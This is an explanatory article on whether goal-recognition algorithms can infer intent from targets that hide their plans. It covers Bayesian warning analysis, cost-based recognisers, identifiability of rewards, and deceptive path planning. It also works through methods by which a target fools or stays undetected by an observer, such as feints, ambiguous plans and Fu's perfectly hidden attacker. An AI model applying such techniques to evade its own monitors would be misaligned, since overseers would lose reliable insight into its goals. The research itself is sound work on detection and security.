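# Can Algorithms Reliably Infer Intent When the Target Conceals Its Plans?

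## What is algorithmic intent inference, and what would make it reliable?

Algorithmic intent inference is the use of a computer program to estimate what an agent is trying to do from traces of its behaviour. The agent may be an army, a driver or a piece of software, and the traces may be troop movements, a route through a city or entries in a network log. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly under the names plan recognition and goal recognition. Much of the early work dealt with agents that were not hiding their goals, such as a person talking to a dialogue system. Military and security users, however, face agents with good reason to mislead observers.

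*Deceptive Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, gives a simple example. A convoy (the target) is taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations. Someone watching the road (the observer) plans to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The observer knows the map and the five candidates, and sees where the convoy is now. From this, a goal-recognition program assigns each destination a probability, with the five adding up to one. It typically does this by working out, for each destination, how far out of its way the convoy has gone if it is heading there.

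Masters and Sardina count the observer's answer as a success when no other destination gets a higher probability than the real one. This standard is easy to meet. An answer that gives the real destination 21% and each of the other four 19.75% counts as a success, yet an observer who acted on it should expect to send the assassin to the wrong place about four times in five.

The convoy's intent is the destination it has committed to and the route it plans to take. Its capability is the set of destinations it could reach, which may be all five if it has a full tank of fuel. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, make a similar distinction for military planning. The course of action that would in theory serve an enemy best, and so threaten the defender most, can differ a good deal from the one the enemy will probably take, because doctrine, culture and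 psychology also influence the enemy's choice. A defender can prepare for the most dangerous course just by counting the enemy's tanks, but preparing for the most likely one requires some view of what the enemy wants.

Predicting the next action is a separate task too. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, list future actions, class of behaviour (say, "aggressive") and goals and plans as different things that a model of another agent might predict. A program could correctly forecast that the convoy will stay on the motorway for ten more kilometres while all five destinations remain possible, or know the destination without knowing the route. *Explicability?* (2018) makes a similar point about concealment, that hiding a goal does not necessarily hide the plan, or vice versa. So a good record at forecasting moves does not by itself show that a program can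 infer goals.

### Targets that ignore, help or mislead the observer

How useful the traces are depends on what the target knows about the observer and wants from it. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, set out the traditional classification. In keyhole recognition, the target is unaware of the observer or acts as if it were. In intended recognition, the target cooperates and tries to make its goal clear, like a driver who signals well before a turn. In deceptive recognition, which *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls obstructed recognition, the target knows about the observer and tries to hide its goal or suggest a false one.

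These labels describe what the observer assumes, which may be wrong. Masters and Vered surveyed model-based methods, which reason from an explicit model of the world the target moves in. They found that keyhole recognition is the default when a paper does not specify the type, and an observer that always assumes it counts as naive. Among these methods, they knew of no framework for deception in which the observer suspected deception. *Deceptive Path Planning*, a 2025 paper with a title similar to Masters and Sardina's, asks how an observer should interpret motion that may be deceptive.

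A target can mislead by hiding the real or by showing the false, as J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley put it in *Cheating*, which draws on war, conjuring and nature. These are usually called dissimulation and simulation (not to be confused with computer simulation). Bell and Whaley's example of hiding is from 1944, when General Patton's Third Army moved north to relieve Bastogne. The Germans were bound to notice the radio traffic, so Patton's deception planners sent movement orders to five "armies", only one of which was real. Their example of showing the false is the corpse that the British dressed as an officer and let wash ashore in Spain with misleading papers.

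Masters and Sardina express both ideas as probabilities over the convoy's five destinations. With perfect dissimulation, each destination has a probability of 20%, so the observer can still guess right one time in five. With simulation, a wrong destination appears most likely. If it has a probability of 60% and the real one 10%, the deception has a magnitude of 50 percentage points, and the assassin goes to the wrong town. The observer can tell from five equal probabilities that the destination is unknown, but a successful simulation produces an answer that looks just like a confident and correct one.

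This division into hiding and showing is widely used, but it is less certain how well it covers real deceptions. Whaley split hiding and showing into three forms each and tested the scheme by sorting a long list of magic tricks into it. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that nobody had shown that independent judges would sort the tricks the same way. The coarse distinction is enough for the observer's purposes, and other theorists arrived at something close to it. The Council also describes a scheme by Daniel and Herbig that separates deceptions that confuse from deceptions that build up one attractive wrong answer.

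### What a quiet border is worth

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the version that he and other CIA analysts tried out for warning of attack:

R = P × L

P is the odds on one hypothesis against another before the evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. In Zlotnick's illustration, a foreign army moves troops to a border, and the analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. L is then 2, and the odds on war double. If L is 1, the evidence changes nothing, however dramatic it looks. Zlotnick thought this happened often near the climax of a crisis. A great power that means only to frighten a small neighbour will also move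 troops, so once the analyst has narrowed "no invasion" to "threats without invasion", the troop movement is almost as likely under either hypothesis.

Suppose the probability of attack is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone observes the border. The border is quiet with probability 0.9 in peacetime, but only 0.1 when an attacker is preparing openly. The likelihood ratio for a quiet border is therefore 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Observing a quiet border changes the odds to 1 to 81, which lowers the probability of attack from 10% to about 1.2%.

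Suppose instead that half of all attackers conceal their preparations so well that their side of the border looks as it does in peacetime. The probability of quiet given a coming attack is then 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood ratio rises to 5/9, and the probability of attack falls only to about 5.8%. If every attacker conceals this well, the ratio is 1 and the probability of attack stays at 10%.

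| Share of attackers that conceal | Probability of quiet, given attack | Probability of attack after quiet | Probability of attack after visible activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 1.2% | 50% |
| One in ten | 0.18 | 2.2% | 48% |
| Half | 0.50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| All | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |

Silence is evidence of peace only to the extent that concealment is unlikely, even after a long period of watching. If half of attackers conceal their plans and the border stays quiet week after week (treating the weeks as independent), an open attacker soon becomes very unlikely. But a concealing attacker is exactly as likely to produce a quiet border as a peaceful neighbor is, so the probability of attack levels off at about 5.3%. The last column shows that concealment also weakens alarming evidence, because fewer attackers produce it.

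In February 1942, Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that a fifth column was waiting for its moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the likelihood ratio to reject this inference. A fifth column might well hold back, but an absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column, so it has to count as evidence against one.

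Some readers of the essay replied that Warren may have had other grounds for believing in a covert organisation, and that silence would then be evidence that it was disciplined rather than disorganised. The border example partly supports them. When half of attackers conceal their plans, concealers account for nine-tenths of the probability of attack that remains after a quiet spell. Silence changes what kind of attacker to expect, but it also makes an attack less likely overall. It would raise the overall probability only if attackers were quieter than peaceful neighbours, which can happen if an army suppresses even its routine radio traffic before a strike. If that made quiet 99% likely before an attack, the estimate would rise only from 10% to 10.9%. In Warren's case, saboteurs could not be quieter than innocent people, who commit no sabotage almost by definition.

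The CIA tried this kind of reasoning during the Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six analysts estimated, at the end of August, the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they listed the evidence that had influenced them, including events that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. They then judged how probable each piece of evidence was if war was coming and if it was not. For five of the six analysts, applying Bayes' rule to these judgments gave a lower probability of war than the analyst's direct estimate, and no attack came.

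This is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowers the estimates looks better in a month that ends in peace. The spread in the opening estimates may be the more useful finding. A quiet border with a likelihood ratio of 1/9 would reduce the lowest of them to 2.7% but the highest only to 39%. Fisk does not record whether anyone allowed for a call-up that Moscow had hidden.

### Four senses of "reliable"

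Reliability is a property of a method over a range of cases, whereas a single estimate about a convoy is only right or wrong. People who call a method reliable may have different ranges and standards in mind.

The most familiar standard is average accuracy. Suppose an observer sounds the alarm whenever the border is not quiet. If attackers prepare openly, this observer detects 90% of attacks and raises no alarm in 90% of peaceful cases, and so is right 90% of the time. But if attacks make up 10% of cases, an observer who never sounds the alarm is also right 90% of the time. Zlotnick saw that this makes testing difficult, because the status quo usually continues and a method can often be right without being tested on the surprises it is meant to detect.

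Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When the observer says 10%, an attack should follow about one time in ten. An observer who says "1.2%" after each quiet spell is perfectly calibrated as long as no attacker conceals its plans. Once half of attackers do, attacks follow 5.8% of quiet spells, nearly five times the stated figure, even though the observer's calculation hasn't changed. An observer can also be calibrated without any insight, by saying "10%" every time when the overall attack rate is 10%.

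A much stricter standard is a guarantee against the worst target, one that may know exactly how the observer reasons and choose its behaviour to defeat that reasoning. The observer who waits for visible activity cannot meet this standard. Against attackers whose borders look just like peacetime, the alarm sounds 10% of the time, just as often as for neighbours who mean no harm, and no rule applied to the same evidence could separate the two. The extreme case in *Cheating* is the dormant mole, a spy who has taken an ordinary job and may not hear from a controller for years. Until then, the mole differs from an honest colleague only in what he may do later. Any guarantee therefore has to rest on some limit to what the target can do or hide, such as the convoy's need to arrive eventually.

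Finally, an estimate can be good enough for one decision but not for another. If a general would mobilise only above 20%, it makes no difference whether the true figure after a quiet spell is 1.2% or 5.8%. But if the general would cancel leave at 3%, mistaking one figure for the other would lead to the wrong decision. Where such thresholds should lie depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

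Researchers mostly measure accuracy, and sometimes calibration, on targets that are not concealing anything. These tests are weak evidence of worst-case performance, partly because they leave out targets that conceal their plans. Two observers can both catch 90% of open attackers even if one would catch most concealers and the other would do no better than chance. Philosophers draw a related distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, between global and local reliability. Global reliability is how often a method gets the truth across all or many of its uses, and local reliability is how often it does so in situations like the present one. An observer facing a target that conceals its plans needs to know the method's local reliability, but usually knows only its global reliability.

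A deceptive target also chooses its behaviour with the observer in mind. Masters and Sardina use goal recognition itself to plan deceptive routes. A formula that ranks destinations by how likely they look also lets the convoy calculate how unlikely its real destination looks at each point on the map. Better accuracy on unsuspecting targets does not prevent this. Robustness to noise, the harder test that developers tend to add, does not prevent it either, because a faulty sensor drops observations without regard to which ones matter, while an adversary hides the ones that do. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that existing recognisers can cope with missing observations and imperfect behaviour, but that their designers have not considered a recogniser that must adapt over repeated encounters with an adversary.

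Expert approval of a program's plans doesn't show that it can handle deception. Kott and Ownby report on CADET, a program that drafted battle plans for the US Army and estimated enemy reactions as it did so. Nine officers graded its plans and human plans without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. None of the officers felt that CADET paid too little attention to the adversary, even though it did no reasoning about deception or concealment.

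A good average record is still somewhat useful if skilled concealment is rare. If one attacker in ten conceals its plans, the correct estimate after a quiet period is 2.2%, and the naive estimate of 1.2% is close enough for many decisions. But a test on unsuspecting targets can't show how many attackers conceal their plans, and the share is likely to be highest among targets with the most to lose from discovery.

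## How do algorithms work out a goal from behaviour?

Early goal-recognition programs relied on a plan library, a stored set of recipes for reaching each goal. A library for network security might hold a recipe for data theft that begins with a scan of a server's ports and ends with a download. When the program detects a port scan, it looks for recipes that contain one and takes the goal from the recipe that fits best. Somebody has to write these recipes, and Albrecht and Stone note that the number of plans to consider often grows exponentially when the hierarchy of actions is complex. A target can also defeat a library by using a plan that is missing from it.

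In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a description of the available actions, with their requirements, effects and costs, and searches for a low-cost way to reach a goal. They assumed that the target is perfectly rational and always follows a plan with the lowest total cost. A goal remains a candidate if at least one lowest-cost plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. In one of their examples, the target is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and the lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. When the plan has to include the observed moves, only "tray" can still be spelled at a cost of 14, so the program rules out the other two.

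This test can only keep or reject a goal, and a single wasted step may be enough to reject all of them. The following year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave each goal a probability instead. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The method depends on the difference:

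Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

If Δ is large, the observed actions would be an expensive detour for a target that wanted G. If it is negative, avoiding those actions would have cost more. The probability of seeing O from a target that wants G is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

and Bayes' rule combines this with the prior probability of G. The constant β expresses how strongly the observer expects the target to prefer cheap plans.

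In the paper's example, the target walks across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. It ends up at E, but its path is not a shortest path to any of them, so the 2009 test would have rejected all six goals. The new method favours A, B and C up to the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh.

They also tested the method on a simulated hacker with about 15 possible goals. With an optimal planner and only a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, and on average only 1.8 goals shared the top rank. But the simulated hacker followed an optimal plan for reaching its goal and didn't try to look like a different kind of attacker.

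### Two goals on a grid

For targets moving across a map, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, showed that a simpler calculation ranks the goals in the same order, apart from rare cases. They first replaced c(G, not O) with the ordinary cheapest cost of getting from the start to the goal. This changes Δ only when every cheapest route to the goal passes through the observed points. They then removed the observed path altogether:

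Δ(g) = cost(n, g) − cost(s, g)

The distance the target has already covered from its start, s, to its current position, n, is the same whichever goal it has in mind, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The estimate then depends only on s and n, so an airport could work out in advance, for each entrance and each spot on the floor, which gate a passenger is probably heading for.

Suppose the target moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per step. It starts at (0, 0), and its goal is either West, at (−4, 6), or East, at (4, 6). Each is ten steps away, and the observer considers them equally probable at the outset. The target walks three squares up and two to the right. East is now five steps away and West nine, so Δ is −5 for East and −1 for West. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

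P(g) = exp(−βΔ(g)) / (sum of exp(−βΔ) over all the goals)

With β = 1, the probability of East is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 98.2%.

| Position | Steps left to East | Steps left to West | P(East), β = 1 | P(East), β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 3) | 7 | 7 | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 3) | 6 | 8 | 88% | 62% |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 9 | 98% | 73% |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 11 | 99.97% | 88% |

The observer's confidence depends heavily on β, which can't be read off the map. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes β as something the observer tunes to how optimal the target seems. A target with a record of clumsy driving would get a low β, and the observer's confidence after the same five steps would then be 73% instead of 98%. A target could therefore lower the observer's confidence by driving badly for a few months beforehand.

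The Masters and Sardina result also concerns only the ranking of the goals, not their probabilities. If the observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood instead of the softmax, the current-position Δ gives East a probability of only 58% at (2, 3), whereas Ramírez and Geffner's own Δ gives 97%. In Masters and Sardina's tests on indoor maps with somewhat wasteful paths, the current-position formula reproduced the original probabilities exactly in only 24% to 37% of cases. The difference matters to an observer who will act when a goal's probability passes some threshold, but not to one who only wants the top-ranked goal.

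### From goals to rewards

Bayesian inverse planning applies the same idea to one action at a time. It usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational target, which can take any action but is exponentially more likely to take those that serve its goal well. At (0, 3) on the grid, with β = 1, an East-bound target has a 44% chance of stepping right and a West-bound one has a 6% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 7.4 for each of the two steps to the right, or 55 for both, which again makes East 98.2% probable.

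Modelling each action takes extra work, but it lets the observer handle actions with uncertain effects and targets with mistaken beliefs. For example, a driver heading for a closed bridge may want to cross the river and not know about the closure. However, Ramírez and Geffner point out that the version Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published in 2009 needs the value of every action in every state for every goal.

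Some newer methods don't use a fixed list of goals. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, describe intent by the location of a goal region, its radius and the time by which the target means to arrive. Their program starts with many random guesses, predicts a track for each, and gives more weight to those whose tracks match the noisy sightings. It recovers the intent quickly in experiments with "compliant" agents, which head for the goal under a control law that the observer knows. Wang and colleagues leave controllers that obscure intent to future work.

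Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function rather than a single destination. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) trace the field back to Ng and Russell, whose early method looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. The maximum-entropy method, which later mostly replaced it, assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its value. Random mistakes do little harm to this method, but a mistake the target repeats can look like a preference. For example, a commuter who has never noticed a shortcut will seem to prefer the longer route.

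### Learned recognisers and their tests

A recogniser can also learn from past behaviour labelled with the goals behind it, without an explicit model of the target's world. Some researchers combine this learning with planning, as in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, which builds on plan costs, and *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023). If all the training examples come from honest targets, the recogniser will not be able to distinguish a feint towards East from a real journey there.

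Large language models can attempt the task without special training. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using problems from standard planning benchmarks with about 14 candidate goals on average. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a given goal must include. This method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. As in the convoy example, an answer counted as correct even if the true goal tied for first place.

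With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, was correct on 47% of problems and the landmark method on 45%. With every action visible, GPT-5.4 reached 79% and the landmark method 99%. GPT-4o, an older model, improved only from 44% to 45%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, did best on the sparse evidence, with 67%, but it named almost five goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. It reached 97% on complete evidence. General knowledge of what people tend to do with trucks and packages can evidently stand in for evidence when there is little of it, but it would be a poor substitute against a target that avoids typical behaviour.

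These benchmarks may also overstate how well the older methods work. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that similar planners produced all the existing test plans, and that the tests do not check whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans. They generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on all of them. In one blocks example with half the actions visible, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

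They then measured precision, the share of the method's chosen goals that were correct, under stricter and looser standards. When the method had to solve only one of the five versions, precision was 57% with a tenth of the actions visible and 90% with half visible. When it had to solve all five, precision fell to 13% and 54%. With all actions visible, the standard made almost no difference.

That experiment involved no deception, but a target that knows which recogniser it faces can choose whichever of the five plans the recogniser handles worst, perhaps with little or no extra effort. The all-five standard is therefore closer to what an observer should expect against such a target, although a determined deceiver could devise many more plans than the five the planner produced.

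### What the methods take for granted

Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions in model-based goal recognition, many of them unstated. The grid shows how a concealing target can undermine the most important ones.

The observer usually has a complete list of goals, but suppose that the target's real destination is an unlisted warehouse at (6, 3). The target walks there by going three squares up and six to the right. The softmax with β = 1 now puts the probability of East at 99.97%, because the probabilities of East and West must add up to one and West fits even worse. The raw costs would give the observer reason to doubt the list, because they show that the route is a detour for every listed goal. For East, the target has taken nine steps and still needs five more, a total of 14 for a ten-step journey. The current-position formula does not show this detour, since Δ for East is −5 at the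 warehouse, just as it was at (2, 3).

The methods also assume that the target prefers plans that are efficient according to the observer's own model. Masters and Vered note that a target can be rational by its own priorities and still look irrational to the observer. A West-bound target that first walks to (2, 3) takes 14 steps instead of ten. An observer who counts only steps would see a mistake, even if the four extra steps keep an assassin away. The observer's map may also be wrong, for instance if it omits a gap in a wall that the target knows about.

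Observations are assumed to be accurate, though some may be missing. A planted sighting at (2, 3) therefore has the same effect on the calculation as a real one, without the target taking a step. Hiding steps can be just as effective. If the target conceals its two steps to the right and lets the observer see the three steps up, the estimate stays at 50%.

Finally, keyhole recognition uses the wrong likelihoods when the target reacts to being watched. Suppose that one in ten West-bound targets feints, and that those that feint take the path to (2, 3) as often as East-bound targets do. The likelihood ratio in favour of East then falls from 55 to 8.6, and the probability of East falls from 98% to 90%. If half of West-bound targets feint, it falls to 66%. As with the quiet border, the right figure depends on how common concealment is. The methods also assume that the goal stays the same, but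 a target can put off its decision, and then there is no committed goal to find yet. Masters and Vered found that, among the model-based methods they surveyed, only those of Baker and colleagues explicitly handle changing goals.

### Many motives for the same behaviour

Even an observer with perfect sightings and unlimited time faces a problem of identifiability, meaning that different explanations can predict exactly the same behaviour. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the target prefers. Others disappear once the observer has watched a rational target in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that remains because the observer doesn't know how rational the target is.

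One approach explains behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the target wants, and a planner p, which is whatever process turns those wants into actions, including all of the target's biases. It assumes the observer already knows the target's policy, which specifies what the target would do in every situation. The task is to find the pair (p, R) that produced this policy.

Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Suppose the target always walks to East. It may want to be at East and be good at getting there, it may want nothing and walk there anyway, or it may want above all to avoid East but always choose the worst action for its own goal.

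Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and takes only a few extra symbols to write down, so a perfectly incompetent target is about as simple as a competent one. Explanations such as "it wants nothing and does this anyway" are among the simplest, because they contain little beyond the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a human, with the right biases in the right amounts, is more complicated than these empty explanations. As evidence, they cite how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

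The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could always invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation in advance.

Knowledge from outside the observed behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, can break the tie. Suppose the observer initially believes that the target is 99% likely to be competent and 1% likely to be perfectly perverse, and that it is equally likely to want East or West. After one walk to East, the probability that it wants East is 99%, which comes entirely from the initial belief about competence. After a thousand such walks it is still 99%, because a competent target that wants East and a perverse one that wants West would both make every one of them.

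An observer can sensibly calibrate a method by studying competence in cases where the goal is known, such as a courier whose delivery addresses are on file. But this makes the same kind of assumption, that the courier wants to deliver the parcels. People make such assumptions constantly and mostly agree on them, which the authors see as a reason not to despair. The assumptions seem safe enough for an army or a convoy, since few analysts need to consider whether a general who keeps winning is trying to lose.

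The theorem is also less of an obstacle to predicting an attack than it may seem, because an observer who knew the full policy would know whether the target attacks when the guards leave, whatever its reasons. A concealing target hides that part of the policy by behaving harmlessly until the guards have gone. Assuming that the target is competent does not solve this problem, which differs from the one that Armstrong and Mindermann study. An honest target going to East and a feinting target going to West are both competent, and both may be standing at (2, 3).

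The observer can use other outside knowledge to tell them apart. If the observer believes that the target set out with enough fuel for 12 steps, it can work out that the target has enough left for seven at (2, 3). East is five steps away and West is nine, so if the target is going to one of the two, it must be East, unless it has more fuel than the observer thinks.

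## How long can a target hide its goal while moving towards it?

A West-bound target with fuel for only 12 steps cannot complete the feint to (2, 3), but it can hide its goal on a shorter route. If it walks straight up the middle of the grid to (0, 6), West and East are equally far away at every step, and the observer's estimate stays at 50%. The observer finds out only when the target turns left, four steps from West. This route takes ten steps, the fewest possible, so the target hides its goal for 60% of the journey without taking any extra steps.

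Deceptive path planning means using the observer's own goal-recognition formula to find routes like this one. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than every other goal. Otherwise the step is deceptive, even if the real goal ties for most probable. The last deceptive point is the position after which all the remaining steps are truthful. On the route up the middle, this point is (0, 6).

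To compare routes, they look at how far the target still has to go after its last deceptive point. In one of their examples, one route reaches that point after 312 steps, with 200 left, and another reaches it after 203 steps, with ten left. The second route is more deceptive by their measure, because the target is almost at its goal when the observer works out where it is going. Circling a false goal delays the discovery without bringing the target closer to its real goal.

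### The radius of maximum probability

Let *a* be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to the real goal, *b* the cost of the cheapest route from the start to a false goal, and *c* the cost of travelling between the two goals. The observer ranks first the goal with the lowest Δ, the distance left minus the distance at the outset. Now take a point on the cheapest route between the two goals, at a distance *x* from the real one and so *c* − *x* from the false one. The goals tie at this point if

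x − a = (c − x) − b

which gives

x = (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina define a goal's radius of maximum probability as the distance from the goal within which the observer always ranks it first. On the grid, *a* and *b* are both 10 and *c* is 8, so the radius around West is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4.

No detour lets the target get closer than this radius without revealing its real goal. A position at distance *x* from the real goal must be at least *c* − *x* from the false one, because the shortest path between the two goals has length *c*. Inside the radius, the real goal is therefore always rated more likely than the false one. If there are several false goals, the smallest radius applies, because the target can use whichever false goal lets it get closest. On a grid, there may be no position at exactly the calculated distance, in which case the true radius is slightly larger.

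A longer route can still make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, as these routes to West show (with β = 1):

| Route to West | Steps | Probability of East on the way up | Distance from West at the last deceptive point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left first, then up | 10 | 0.03% | 10 |
| Up the middle, then left | 10 | 50% | 4 |
| Up one column to the right | 12 | 88% | 4 |
| Up two columns to the right | 14 | 98% | 4 |
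| By way of East | 18 | 99.97% | 4 |

Each route is two steps longer than the one in the column to its left. The observer gets four steps of warning on each of the last four routes, but on the 18-step route the observer has probably already sent its forces to East by the time the warning comes.

The radius depends heavily on where the goals are. When they are equally far from the start, it is half the distance between them, so an observer can't tell apart two goals that are two steps apart until the target's last step. This matters little if the observer can defend both at once. If the false goal is eight steps beyond the real one on the same road, *b* is 18 and the radius is zero. Every step towards the real goal is also a step towards the false one, so the observer learns which is real only when the target stops. If the false goal is instead on the way, two steps from the start, the radius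 is 8 and the target reveals its goal as soon as it walks past the false one.

### What hiding cost in 50 test problems

Masters and Sardina tested several planning methods on 50 problems from two video-game maps. Each problem had three randomly placed false goals. They checked every route at intervals between the start and the radius, using Ramírez and Geffner's recognition method as the observer.

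| Route | Average cost | Extra cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 215.9 | – | 40% | 12% |
| Through the deceptive point nearest the goal | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| Deceptive steps only | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| By way of a false goal | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |

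The shortest fully deceptive routes all stayed deceptive up to the radius and were about 15% longer than the shortest routes overall. Nearly all of the extra length came from going through the deceptive point nearest the goal. Avoiding every truthful step on the way added only another 1.4%.

Halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest routes still counted as deceptive, although the planner had used no deceptive strategy. Routes to different places often start out the same, so an observer shouldn't take its own uncertainty as a sign of deception.

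Going by way of a false goal has a drawback that the table doesn't show. A human who sees the convoy drive through a town without stopping knows at once that the town wasn't the destination. But the recognition program keeps ranking the town above the real goal until the convoy reaches the radius around that goal, because the ranking depends only on the start and the current position.

Some targets can't spare even 15%. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) plans a drive through Manhattan using real traffic speeds. When the driver needed at least an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, the best plan was the shortest route. With 40 minutes, the driver had time to cross town towards a false goal first. An observer who knows the deadline can therefore rule out some feints, as with the fuel limit. But a route like the one up the middle of the grid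 fits any deadline the target could meet.

These results are for a naive observer that sees every step. The target also knows which formula the observer uses and that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely. The 2025 paper *Deceptive Path Planning*, which instead studies an observer that expects deception, points out that earlier work typically gives the deceiver this knowledge. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) lets a team of targets change their goals, decoys and degree of deception along the way, but the adversary is still a passive observer who expects optimal paths.

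A target that doesn't know what the observer believes can't tell how well its path hides its goal. Suppose the observer begins 88% sure of West, perhaps because the last convoy went there. The target walks up the middle, believing that this keeps the observer at 50%, but the observer stays 88% sure of West the whole way. To bring the estimate down to 50%, the target would have to walk one column further to the right, which takes 12 steps, and the radius around West would grow from 4 to 5.

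### When the observer misses some of the steps

An observer that sees everything always learns the target's goal eventually, because it sees where the target stops. An observer with poorer sensors may never learn it. For example, if the observer on the grid can detect the target's row but not its column, a target that walks up the middle and turns left produces the same readings as one that turns right. Even after the target arrives, the observer can't tell which goal it reached.

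Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, look for k-ambiguous plans, which achieve the real goal while keeping the complete record of observations consistent with at least k of the candidate goals. Their observer knows what actions are available and how the sensors work, and it receives the whole record once the plan is finished.

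In one demonstration, a robot adds sugar to a cup while hiding the recipe from a person nearby. It first distracts the person by asking them to stir something, then picks up an unlabelled container of sugar rather than a labelled one. The person notices only that the robot picked up an ingredient and poured it. The ingredient could just as well be salt, so the plan is 2-ambiguous.

Such plans can be longer than ordinary ones. In one of their examples, a robot arm has to put block A on block B, and the observer can tell a lift from a drop but can't tell the blocks apart. The ordinary plan takes six actions. A plan consistent with three goals takes 12, because the arm then picks up and puts down other blocks only to confuse the observer. Masters and Sardina describe a military example, an experiment by Root and colleagues in which drones scouted a ground route. The drones also flew over every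 other road that could carry military traffic, so even a defender who watched all the flights would have no reason to think one road more likely than another.

The 12 actions can be consistent with three goals without making them equally likely. An observer who weighs the cost of plans, as in the previous section, might find that one goal explains the actions much better than the others. Kulkarni and colleagues also assume that the observer has no access to the target's planner. With access, the observer could run the planner for each goal and see which goal produces the same actions. They suggest that the target could prevent this by adding some randomness to its planning.

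### Hiding with probability one

The attacker in Fu (2022) has a harder task, because it must be certain both of reaching its goal and of remaining undetected until then. It poses as an ordinary user of a system in which actions have partly random results. The defender knows what ordinary users want but not what the attacker wants. It keeps a list of the positions the agent could be in, and after each observation it removes any that no longer fit. It also removes any position where an ordinary user would never have taken the observed action, because that action might have made the user's own goal unreachable. If the list is ever empty, no ordinary user could have produced the behaviour, so the defender detects the attacker.

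Fu proves that the attacker can find a perfectly hidden strategy by treating the defender's list as part of the map. A standard planning algorithm can then check whether the attacker can reach its goal with probability one without ever emptying the list.

A defender that assumes it is watching a user can lose track of an attacker. In a small example, two rooms look identical to the defender's sensor. A user might press a certain button in the first room but never would in the second, because there the button leads to the attacker's goal. When the attacker presses the button in the second room, the defender concludes that the agent must have been in the first, so its list of possible positions no longer includes the attacker's true position.

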